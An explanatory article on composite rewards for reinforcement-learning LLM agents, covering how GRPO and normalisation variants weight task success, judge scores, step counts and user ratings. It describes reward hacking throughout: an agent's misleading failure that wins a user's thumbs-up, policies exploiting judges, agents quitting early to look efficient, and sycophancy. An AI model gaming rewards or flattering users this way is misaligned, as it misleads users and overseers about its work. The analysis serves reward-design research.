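# Composite reward design for LLM agents: combining task success, judged quality, step efficiency and sparse user feedback

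## What is a composite reward, and what does each of its four signals measure?

A composite reward is a single training score that combines several signals. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards the behaviour that scored well. For an LLM agent (a large language model that works through many steps, calling tools, editing files or clicking through web pages), the score commonly combines four signals: a program's check of whether the task got done, a second language model's grade for the work, a count of the steps the agent took, and occasional user feedback, such as a thumbs-up or a complaint.

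Developers commonly combine several reward signals. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes a reward that adds an accuracy score and a format score at equal weight. A later training stage sums rewards for reasoning, for general helpfulness and safety, and for keeping to one language. Developers typically use fixed weighted sums to balance several aims, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape a model's behaviour. OpenAI had just withdrawn a ChatGPT update that flattered users. It believed that several changes, including a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had together weakened its main reward signal.

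### How a score changes the agent

Training starts with a set of tasks, such as fixing a bug or refunding a customer's order. The agent works on a task until it finishes, gives up or hits a limit. This complete attempt is called a run, rollout or trajectory. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next action at every point in a run. When the run ends, the reward function gives it a numerical score. The agent is never shown the correct actions, so the training algorithm uses this score to adjust the model's parameters, making actions in high-scoring runs more likely and those in low-scoring runs less likely.

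*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form for an agent's reward, with one reward for completing the task, smaller rewards for progress at individual steps, and zero otherwise. Often only the completion reward exists. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reward for agents that operate graphical interfaces as +1 on completion and 0 for every earlier step, in runs of 50 to 200 steps, so a single number scores the whole run.

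A raw score also needs something to compare it with. A score of 0.9 might be poor on an easy task and excellent on a hard one. Training algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, and what remains is the advantage: how much better the run did than expected. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model, often as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has the policy attempt the same task several times and takes the group's mean score as the baseline:

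advantage of a run = (its score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

In the basic version, every token the model wrote during the run receives this same advantage. Training makes a run more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *DeepSeekMath* sampled groups of 64 answers per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* sampled groups of 16.

Only score differences within a group therefore affect training, and adding ten points to every run's score leaves the advantages unchanged. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the advantages in a group always sum to zero, so one run's advantage can rise only if others fall, and that a group with identical scores contributes no update. This happens often under a pass-or-fail reward. If the agent solves a task with probability p and attempts it G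 times, the chance that all G runs get the same score is p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to show that both very easy and very hard tasks waste computation. Even when the agent solves a task nine times in ten, all the runs in a group of eight get the same score about 43% of the time. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a smartphone agent that is trained on tasks of middling difficulty for this reason.

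When eight runs all succeed, the agent learns nothing from a reward based only on task success. With a composite reward, it learns to prefer the higher-quality or shorter runs, because the eight rarely share the same quality grade and number of steps. When all eight fail, it likewise learns to prefer some failures over others, which is less clearly desirable.

Dividing by the standard deviation puts groups with large and small spreads on the same scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that, as a side effect, advantages grow in groups where nearly every run gets the same reward. The division also changes how much effect a weight has during training.

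### Task success

Task success, or the verifiable outcome, measures what a program can confirm about the result, such as whether the tests pass, the database holds the right refund, or the browser reached the right page. The value is usually 0 or 1. Such a check tends to need little compute and can score every run of the task, but writing it takes a lot of work. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* that rule-based checkers need engineering for each task and are hard to extend to new tasks or apps. Many tasks, such as writing a market summary or a tactful email, have no end state that a program could check.

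Checks can fail correct solutions and pass incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark that asks models to build features in real code repositories and grades them with tests, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task description never mentioned, so correct solutions fail. Others barely exercise the feature, so incomplete solutions pass; human reviewers picked this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The audit concerns an evaluation, but an agent trained on tasks like these would lose reward for correct solutions and earn it for incomplete ones.

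Even a sound check misses a lot. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told where each came from. Roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests would not have been merged. The maintainers' objections included bad style, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem. The estimate adjusts for noise in the reviews, since the same maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. METR cautions that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may well write tidier code. Still, a reward based only on tests gives the same score to a passing change that maintainers would merge and one they would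 reject.

An agent can also pass the tests but take unnecessary steps or reach the right result in an unacceptable way, such as by issuing a correct refund without the eligibility check that company rules require. Tests don't detect when an explanation confuses a user, either. Developers add judged quality, step counts and user ratings to cover these gaps.

### Judged quality

A judge is a language model that grades another model's work, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes the common way to turn a rubric into a score. The developer gives each criterion a weight, and the judge answers true or false for each one. The score is the total weight of the criteria the work meets, divided by the total of all positive weights. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the work meets the first and third, it scores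 0.7. If all the weights are positive, the score runs from 0 to 1. A criterion can also have a negative weight, for something the work should avoid.

A judge can score any run, even if its task has no checker, but each verdict uses tokens. With GPT-5-mini, Wang and colleagues measured 3,500 tokens per run for a simple judge and 21,900 for a more elaborate one that was no more accurate. *DeepSeek-R1* trained on 512 runs per step. At that batch size, the simple judge would read about 1.8 million tokens per step and the elaborate one about 11 million.

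Wang and colleagues measured how often judges are right by testing six judging methods on five language models against human labels for 931 runs on Android phones. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Some of these runs were hard for people too, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences. In *ParaAgent* (2026), on a set of 100 runs, the judge that supplies the training reward matched human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. *CUA-Universe* (2026) reports 97% agreement for a judge of computer-use agents, which is probably near the upper end of what a careful set-up currently achieves. These figures come from different tasks and questions, so they can't be used to rank the judges. Whether a run succeeded presumably leaves less room for opinion than whether an answer is useful.

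A judge's errors can also be skewed towards rejecting or accepting runs. Wang and colleagues found that judges built on one model tended to reject good runs, while those built on another tended to accept bad ones. Yang and colleagues list other known weaknesses: judges favour answers in certain positions, favour long answers, and are less reliable on complicated facts.

The quality signal depends heavily on what the judge reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and planted one fault in each copy. Four of the six fault types, such as giving a refund without checking eligibility, left the final reply unchanged. A judge that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching faultless runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults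 at all. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, caught all the faults of these four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. However, it was poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises to customers, it flagged one every time and the other three only once in 42 cases. The testbed is small and the faults are artificial, but any judge that reads only the request and the reply cannot detect faults that leave both unchanged.

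Agreement figures like these are a limited guide to training because they come from judges grading runs that had not been optimised for the judge's score. A policy in training has thousands of chances to learn what the judge overrates. DeepSeek kept model-based rewards out of its reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them, and in its last training stage it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

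### Step efficiency

The efficiency signal measures how many steps, tokens or tool calls the agent used, or how much time it took. It is exact, available for every run, and takes very little effort to collect. A step penalty usually stays at zero up to some allowance and then grows. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), on agents that should decline dangerous actions, adds a judged safety score of 0 to 3 to a format score of 0 to 2 and subtracts a penalty for any turn longer than 400 tokens. The penalty rises by one point for every further 400 tokens, with no upper limit, so a turn of 1,200 tokens loses two points. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* uses a ratio instead. Half of its reward is the share of necessary sub-goals that the agent reached, and half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. As printed, the efficiency half does not depend on whether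 the agent reached any sub-goals.

Efficiency terms have real waste to remove. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software problems. Token use could differ up to thirtyfold between runs of the same task, though the highest count was typically about twice the lowest. Accuracy peaked at intermediate token use and then levelled off, and the runs that used more tokens viewed and edited the same files repeatedly much more often.

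The count is reliable but easy to misinterpret. Fewer tokens do not always save money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a case in which developers removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent, but the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns recovering the missing information. The same paper notes that failed attempts cost more than successful ones, so a step penalty partly punishes failure a second time. The penalty also treats steps spent going in circles the same as steps spent checking work. A low count does not prove efficiency either, because an agent can keep a run short by stopping before it finishes the task.

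### User feedback

User feedback includes explicit ratings and behaviour that a developer treats as a rating, such as keeping an edit or sending a complaint. It is the only one of the four signals that comes from the person the work was for. A simple scheme scores it as −1, 0 or +1. Once a product has users, collecting their clicks takes almost no effort, but clicks are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a heart reaction. At that rate, the 512 runs in each *DeepSeek-R1* training step would receive about one heart every two steps, even if users saw every run. GRPO also needs a group of attempts at the same task, and a user normally sees only one.

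The few users who respond are also unrepresentative, and their ratings reflect the occasion as much as the quality of the work. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), people leave feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. The paper cites a deployed system whose raw feedback implied that 34% of its responses were good, when the corrected estimate was 83%. Hearts at Meta have the opposite bias. Han and colleagues found them clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, often as a warm way of ending a conversation. Users also seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one, so the model that the team trained to predict hearts sometimes gave valid refusals lower scores.

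### The weighted sum and four example runs

The plainest way to combine the signals is to multiply each by a weight and add:

R = wT × T + wQ × Q − wS × S + wU × U

Here T is 1 if the task check passes and 0 if it fails. Q is the judge's score, from 0 to 1. S, the step penalty, is the number of steps beyond 10, divided by 20 and capped at 1, so it is 0 for a run of 10 steps or fewer and 1 for a run of 30 or more. U is the user's rating of −1, 0 or +1. It is also 0 when nobody rates the run, so a missing rating counts the same as a neutral one.

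Suppose a developer sets the weights at 1 for success, 0.5 for quality, 0.3 for step efficiency and 0.2 for user feedback, and the agent attempts one task four times. Run A succeeds in 30 steps with mediocre work. Run B succeeds in 10 steps with somewhat better work. Run C fails after 5 steps but writes a polished report that misleads the user into clicking thumbs-up. Run D fails after 30 steps and produces little.

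| Run | T | Q | S | U | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow success | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.20 − 0.30 = 0.90 | +0.42 |
| B: quick success | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 0.30 = 1.30 | +1.18 |
| C: polished failure | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +1 | 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65 | −0.05 |
| D: long failure | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 − 0.30 = −0.15 | −1.56 |

The group mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.53. If the reward were task success alone, A and B would each have an advantage of +1, and C and D would each have −1. The composite reward separates the quick success from the slow one, as the developer wanted. It also separates the two failures, and C's reward is so close to the mean that training barely discourages it.

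The weights determine how much of one signal offsets another. Each step beyond the tenth lowers the reward by 0.015, up to the ceiling. A thumbs-up adds as much reward as a 0.4 increase in quality, and the full step penalty cancels a 0.6 increase. The smaller terms can together outweigh success, even though its weight is 1. A failure with the best marks on everything else scores 0.70, while a success with the worst marks scores 0.50. One way to prevent this is gating, which rewards quality or other extras only when the task succeeds.

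Now suppose the developer finds the successful work too sloppy and doubles the quality weight to 1.0. Run B rises to 1.60 and D to 0.00. Run A, the slow success, scores 1 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 1.10, and run C, the polished failure, scores 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.10. The group mean is now 0.95, so A and C are both 0.15 above it, and the update reinforces them equally. Without the thumbs-up, C would have scored exactly the group mean. With it, C's advantage turns positive once the quality weight passes about 0.57, well below 1.0.

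## What does a weight actually do during training?

In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate. In the four-run example, quality has a weight of 0.5 and success a weight of 1, so wQ/wT is 0.5 and a full point of judged quality adds half as much reward as a success. Making up for a failed task would take two points of quality, but the judge's scale stops at one, so quality alone can't do it. The rate is also constant. Moving from 0.2 to 0.3 on the judge's scale adds as much reward as moving from 0.8 to 0.9, and the gain is the same in failed and successful runs.

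Under GRPO, only the ratios between weights matter. Multiplying every weight by ten also multiplies the score differences within a group and their standard deviation by ten, so the advantages stay the same. A weight's effect also depends on how its component is scaled. The example divides excess steps by 20 before applying the weight of 0.3. Dividing by 40 with the same weight would halve the penalty for each extra step. A published weight is therefore hard to interpret without the range of the component it multiplies.

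Exchange rates describe the trade-offs the developer asked for, but a component's effect on the policy also depends on how much its score varies between runs of the same task.

### Weight times spread

If the judge gives every run in a group 0.7, quality drops out of the update, whatever its weight. More generally, a component's influence grows with its weight multiplied by its spread, meaning its standard deviation within the group. The variance of the composite score R makes this precise:

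Var(R) = Σ wₖ²σₖ² + 2 Σ wₖwₗ Cov(k, l)

Here σₖ is the spread of component k, and the second sum runs over every pair of components. The covariance Cov(k, l) is positive when runs that score high on one component tend to score high on the other, and negative when they tend to score low on it. The step penalty has a weight of −0.3.

The formula gives the following breakdown for the four runs. Each component's share is its weighted variance plus its weighted covariances with the other three, divided by the total variance of 0.28.

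| Component | Weight | Spread | Weight × spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75.7% |
| Quality | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 8.7% |
| Step penalty | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 16.0% |
| User rating | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.09 | −0.4% |

The step penalty has almost twice the influence of quality, despite its smaller weight, because the penalty is either 0 or 1 while the judge's scores range only from 0.3 to 0.9. The user rating has a slightly negative share because the only thumbs-up went to run C, a failure, which narrows the gap between successes and failures. The same weights would produce different shares in another group.

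The extreme case is a group in which every run fails. Every run then gets the same success reward, so the other components determine the whole update. Suppose only quality differs, and the judge gives four failed runs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO's advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 whether the quality weight is 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005. The weight cancels out because it scales the rewards' differences from their mean and their standard deviation equally, and GRPO divides the first by the second.

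*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows that even a bonus much smaller than the success reward can ruin training. Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with a reward of 10 for success. At every step the agent also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These bonuses add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, yet every model that kept receiving them under ordinary GRPO collapsed. The agents learned to predict perfectly by staying in situations where nothing surprising happened, used up all 50 steps, and stopped completing tasks.

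Lowering the bonus did not help. Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01 on the 4-billion-parameter model, and success ended at 1% or below each time, against 49.5% without the bonus. In the all-fail groups, advantages reached about ±7 to ±9 at all three coefficients. They could grow so large because the training code computed the standard deviation over every step of every run, up to 200 values. When he stopped dividing by the standard deviation and changed nothing else, success returned to 51.6%. A matching run without the bonus reached 52.6%, so the bonus had not helped.

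The cancellation holds only while one component accounts for nearly all of the spread. If two small components vary by similar amounts, their ratio still matters, and a tiny bonus stays tiny in a group with both successes and failures. Most of Wang's comparisons use a single training run per setting, although eleven separate runs collapsed. In practice, a developer can't make a secondary component safe on hard tasks just by giving it a small weight.

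### Normalising each component separately

A developer may not want influence to depend on whatever spread a component happens to have. One remedy is to rescale every component by its own mean and standard deviation within the group, and only then apply the weights and add:

advantage of a run = Σ wₖ × (its score on component k − group mean of k) ÷ σₖ

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) proposed this per-component normalisation for GRPO in *GDPO* (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization). *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) proposed it separately for image classification. GDPO adds a last step that rescales the advantages across the whole training batch, so that they don't grow as the developer adds components.

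The argument for GDPO starts from a very small case, with two runs and two pass-or-fail rewards. One run earns neither reward. If the other earns one of them, the totals are 0 and 1. If it earns both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO converts either pair into advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, so a run that met both objectives gets no more reinforcement than a run that met one. With separate normalisation, the advantages are ±0.71 when the runs differ on one reward and ±1.41 when they differ on both. (These figures use the version of the standard deviation that divides by the number of runs minus one. The version in the four-run example would give ±1 and ±2.)

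GRPO maps the six possible pairs of totals onto only two sets of advantages. Liu and colleagues show that the number of distinct advantages grows much faster under GDPO as runs or rewards are added. They also give a three-run case in which the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. All three totals equal 1, so GRPO provides no learning signal. They state that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages here, but with equal weights it would also produce zeros, because the second reward is 1 minus the first and the two normalised values cancel for every run. The same happens with any two equally weighted rewards whose total is constant.

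*BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves a more general version of the argument. If two runs have the same weighted sum, GRPO must give them the same advantage, while separate normalisation usually gives them different ones. Whether GRPO's equal treatment is a defect depends on what the developer meant by the weights. If they were set as exchange rates, runs with equal sums should count as equally good. A larger number of distinct advantages isn't a benefit in itself, since random errors by a judge would also create them.

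The experimental evidence is stronger. Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, scored whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, scored the output format. At equal weights, the format reward could therefore change the total by only a sixth as much as the correctness reward. The researchers averaged their results over five training runs.

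| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO is modestly ahead on both measures. More surprisingly, the variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation scored 0%, although the same change rescued Wang's agents. Liu and colleagues describe the failure as instability in training. Another plausible reason is that, without division, small differences aren't enlarged. When four runs have equally correct tool calls, only format separates them, and division turns that difference into a full-sized advantage. Without it, the format difference keeps its raw size of 1 and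 competes with correctness differences of up to 6 in other groups. Enlarging small differences ruined Wang's agents by favoring predictable surroundings, which the developers didn't want, but here it may have taught the models the correct format, which the developers did want.

For mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and another was for keeping the answer within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of DeepSeek-R1-7B's answers on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, exceeded the limit, and its accuracy was 55.4%. GRPO cut the overlong answers to 2.1% but lowered accuracy to 50.2%, while GDPO cut them to 0.2% and lowered accuracy to 53.1%. GDPO therefore left fewer overlong answers than GRPO and lost less accuracy.

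### Separate normalisation applied to the four runs

In the four-run example, normalising each component separately produces a result the developer probably would not want. The weights are still 1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table shows each component's contribution after normalising and weighting, with small differences due to rounding.

| Run | Success | Quality | Steps | Rating | New advantage | Advantage from plain sum |
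|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow success | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.12 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| B: quick success | +1.00 | +0.11 | +0.30 | −0.12 | +1.29 | +1.18 |
| C: polished failure | −1.00 | +0.76 | +0.30 | +0.35 | +0.41 | −0.05 |
| D: long failure | −1.00 | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.12 | −1.96 | −1.56 |

Under the plain sum, the slow success scored well above the polished failure. Now the polished failure scores higher, and training reinforces it more strongly. GDPO's final rescaling across the batch would change the size of the advantages but not their order or signs, because they already sum to zero in every group.

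Dividing a component by its spread has the same effect on the ranking as dividing its weight by that spread, so within this group, separate normalisation is equivalent to a plain sum with different weights. With the success weight kept at 1, the others become 1.09 for quality, 0.3 for steps and 0.23 for the rating. The quality weight more than doubles because the judge's scores were close together. A and C tie in the plain sum when the quality weight is 1.0, so 1.09 puts C ahead.

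Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, derive the general formula. When one run's raw score on component k rises slightly, its advantage changes by

(wₖ ÷ σₖ) × (1 − 1/G − Aₖ²/G)

where G is the number of runs and Aₖ is the run's normalised score on that component. The first factor shows that a narrow spread makes a component expensive. The developer sets wₖ once, but σₖ changes from task to task and as training proceeds, so the real exchange rates change with it.

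When one run in a group of G has a rating and the others have zero, its normalised rating is √(G − 1). That is 1.7 in a group of four, 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. In a group of 64 where half the runs succeed, a thumbs-up with a weight of 0.2 would be worth about 0.8 of a success, four times the rate the developer set. A lone rating of +0.1 normalises to the same value as a lone +1. In the formula above, the second factor becomes zero. With only four runs, the magnification is slight and most of C's gain comes from quality, but the rating still changes the result, since without it A would lead C by 0.37 to 0.06.

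A lone success gets the same boost, which is usually welcome because a rare success on a hard task is worth learning from. A click from one user is much weaker evidence, but separate normalisation boosts both signals because they are rare.

Normalisation can also amplify noise in a judge's scores. If a judge gives two equally good runs 0.60 and 0.62, normalisation turns those quality scores into −1 and +1, as far apart as a success and a failure in an evenly split group. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses a reward as true quality plus random error. In that analysis, dividing by the standard deviation helps when scores are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and close together. In the paper's experiments with a learned reward model, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the model's writing. Removing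 it made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies agents, gives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound, all else being equal.

Both analyses concern a single score. When a plain sum includes a reliable success check, the check usually keeps the overall spread large, so small errors by the judge stay small. Normalising each component separately removes that protection because it divides the judge's scores by their own narrow spread.

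### How well the GDPO results hold up elsewhere

Other groups have had mixed results with GDPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2% higher average accuracy with GDPO than with GRPO on questions about images. Jiang and colleagues found much worse results on mathematics, again with rewards for correctness and for staying within a length limit. With Qwen3-4B-Base, summing the rewards gave 38.99% accuracy and kept 96.39% of answers within the limit. GDPO kept 97.81% within the limit, but its accuracy was 13.41%, roughly half the untrained model's 25.78%. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy also fell, to 14.69%.

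Part of the explanation may be that the length reward varied little, because the untrained models already kept between 90% and 94% of their answers within the limit. In a group where nine answers in ten fit, separate normalisation gives the overlong one −3 on length and each of the others +0.33. The model therefore gets a strong push towards brevity even though most of its answers are already short enough. However, Jiang and colleagues also tested per-component normalisation without the final rescaling across the batch, and that version reached 38.75%, level with the plain sum. So the batch step, or the way it interacted with the rest of their set-up, must have contributed. The GDPO paper had reported that leaving this step out occasionally made training fail.

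On tool calling, the same team found that GDPO was more accurate than the plain sum for both models tested, at 52.73% against 51.02% and 60.13% against 58.38%. However, the larger model's format compliance was lower with GDPO, at 68.12% against 76.42%. Together, these results suggest that separate normalisation helps when it corrects an accidental difference in scale, such as a six-point correctness reward next to a one-point format reward. It seems riskier when a component's spread is narrow because the runs hardly differ or because only one of them has a rating. Jiang and colleagues' method multiplies each weight by the component's current spread, which cancels the normalisation's division by that spread and restores the plain sum's ranking of runs within a group.

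### Components that overlap

The covariances between components also matter. In the four runs, the quality score, the saving in steps and the user rating all favour run C, and their pairwise correlations range from 0.58 to 0.88. Together they act more like one large component than three small ones, and in C's case that component works against task success.

When rewards overlap, an outcome can also earn more than its listed weight. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) used seven rewards to train models to write programs. The weights included 0.05 for valid syntax, 0.05 for compiling, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. A program can't pass the tests unless it runs, can't run unless it compiles, and can't compile without valid syntax. A program that passes therefore earns all four rewards, 0.95 more than one that doesn't parse, even though the listed weight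 for passing is 0.60. Compared with a program that runs but fails a test, it earns 0.60 more, plus whatever it earns for speed. A developer may want these overlapping rewards, since they give the model partial credit on the way.

The paper mainly concerns the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. The square of this denominator is the variance of the summed reward, which includes the covariances between components. The denominator therefore grows when components rise and fall together, making the advantages smaller, and shrinks when they conflict, making the advantages larger. Chen and colleagues point out that conflicting components can nearly cancel, leaving a denominator close to zero that magnifies noise. Suppose one of two successful runs gains 0.30 for quality but loses 0.29 for extra steps. The runs' rewards then differ by only 0.01, but GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1.

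Scale also distorts the denominator. In an example by Hu and colleagues, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98 and a third is nearly unrelated to either. The third varies over a much larger range, so its variance makes up 91.1% of the total. The strong correlation between the other two therefore barely affects the denominator.

CorrGRPO, their remedy, keeps GRPO's numerator, which is each run's weighted sum minus the group mean. It divides this by the square root of the summed correlations between components, counting each component's correlation with itself as 1. Correlations have no units, so a component with a large range no longer dominates the denominator. All the runs in a group share the same denominator, so CorrGRPO keeps the developer's exchange rates, ranks the runs exactly as GRPO does, and changes only the size of each group's update. For the four runs, the denominator rises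 from 0.53 to about 2.66, and every advantage shrinks to about a fifth. Run C's advantage stays just below zero and below run A's.

Hu and colleagues compared the methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, averaging the share of problems solved over four programming benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
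| 3B | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO scores about the same as GRPO for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. CorrGRPO scores highest at every size. CorrGRPO was also tested on agents that must finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the output of their tools. The reward for finishing the task can conflict with the reward for resisting the attack, because an agent can stay safe by avoiding its tools but is then useless to the user. On Agent Security Bench, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.88% with CorrGRPO and 31.38% with GRPO on a measure that combines the two goals, although the gains for the other two models were much smaller.

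Since CorrGRPO never reorders the runs in a group, its gains must come from changing the size of the updates. Some of the improvement may come from smaller updates alone. The paper reports that CorrGRPO's models often kept more variety in their outputs for longer, which is consistent with this explanation.

The method doesn't stop double counting either. If a developer adds a second quality score that always matches the first, quality's weight relative to success doubles in the numerator, and the shared denominator can't reverse that. Hu and colleagues show that duplicating a reward leaves the advantage unchanged under their method, but their case has no other component for the duplicate to outweigh. A developer who suspects overlap has to check the correlations between components and lower the weights or drop a component.

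### When a new weight changes nothing

Even with the exchange rates under control, adjusting a weight may not change the trained agent much. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with a correctness weight of 1 and length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Cutting the length weight from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points under GRPO, and by 1.3 and 0.6 points under GDPO. Going from 0.75 to 0.5 didn't consistently make overlong answers more common. They became clearly more common on AIME only at a weight of 0.25.

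They attribute this to the model learning the easier objective first. A model can shorten its answers almost at once, but it takes far longer to learn to solve harder problems. When they trained the smaller DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, its length score reached the maximum within about 100 of 500 steps under both methods, and correctness dropped during that phase. Correctness then recovered and kept improving under GDPO, while under GRPO it began to decline again after about 400 steps. A somewhat lower length weight presumably slows the early phase without changing where it ends, because the model still learns to write short answers as long as they increase its reward.

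Once nearly all answers fit the length limit, the length component barely varies and its weight hardly matters. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* argues that a format reward which saturates early can dominate the total and dilute the accuracy reward. But a reward that every run earns can't have this effect, because subtracting the group mean removes it. The harm is more likely to occur while the model is still learning the format, or later in groups where a single run breaks it.

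Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also observed that models learn some objectives faster than others. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO and an accuracy weight of 0.5, the best checkpoints averaged 83.2% accuracy and 701 tokens per answer. Shifting half of that weight to conciseness and clarity shortened answers by about 7%, to 650 tokens, and left accuracy essentially the same, at 83.7%.

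Weights do work as expected in some settings. *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used GDPO to train models that convert musical notes into short, editable programs. One reward measured how faithfully the program reproduced the music, and a judge scored its readability against 12 yes-or-no criteria. With the faithfulness weight fixed at 1, raising the readability weight made the programs more readable and less faithful. With no readability reward, the model came close to transcribing the music note by note. The team chose a readability weight of 0.5.

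The difference is probably because both of these rewards are graded and neither was close to its maximum. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 0.7 out of 1 on each for synthetic music, so either could still rise at the expense of the other. A length limit, by contrast, is pass-or-fail, and a model can satisfy it almost completely. Liu and colleagues found that their weights had a steadier effect once they gave the length reward only for correct answers.

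### Trade-offs that no fixed weights can reach

Fixed weights also have a geometric limit. Every policy that training could produce can be plotted by its average score on each objective. The Pareto front consists of the policies that can't improve on one objective without getting worse on another. A developer would want to end up somewhere on this front, but as Lu and colleagues explain, adjusting the weights can reach only some parts of it.

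In a hypothetical example with three policies, the thorough one completes 90% of its tasks but stays within the step allowance in only 30% of runs. The hasty one completes 30% and stays within the allowance in 90% of runs. The balanced one achieves 55% on both. All three are on the Pareto front because none is at least as good as another on both measures. The reward gives success a weight of w and efficiency a weight of 1 − w.

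| Policy | Success | Within allowance | Score at w = 0.4 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Hasty | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The balanced policy scores 0.55 at every weight, and one of the other two always scores at least 0.60, so no choice of w makes the balanced policy best. On the plot, its point lies below the straight line between the other two, in a concave stretch where the front bends inwards. A fixed set of weights corresponds to a straight line that moves outwards until it touches the last available point, and that point is never in a concave stretch. If the balanced policy scored 65% on both measures, it would lie outside the line between the other two and be the best choice for any w between about 0.42 and 0.58.

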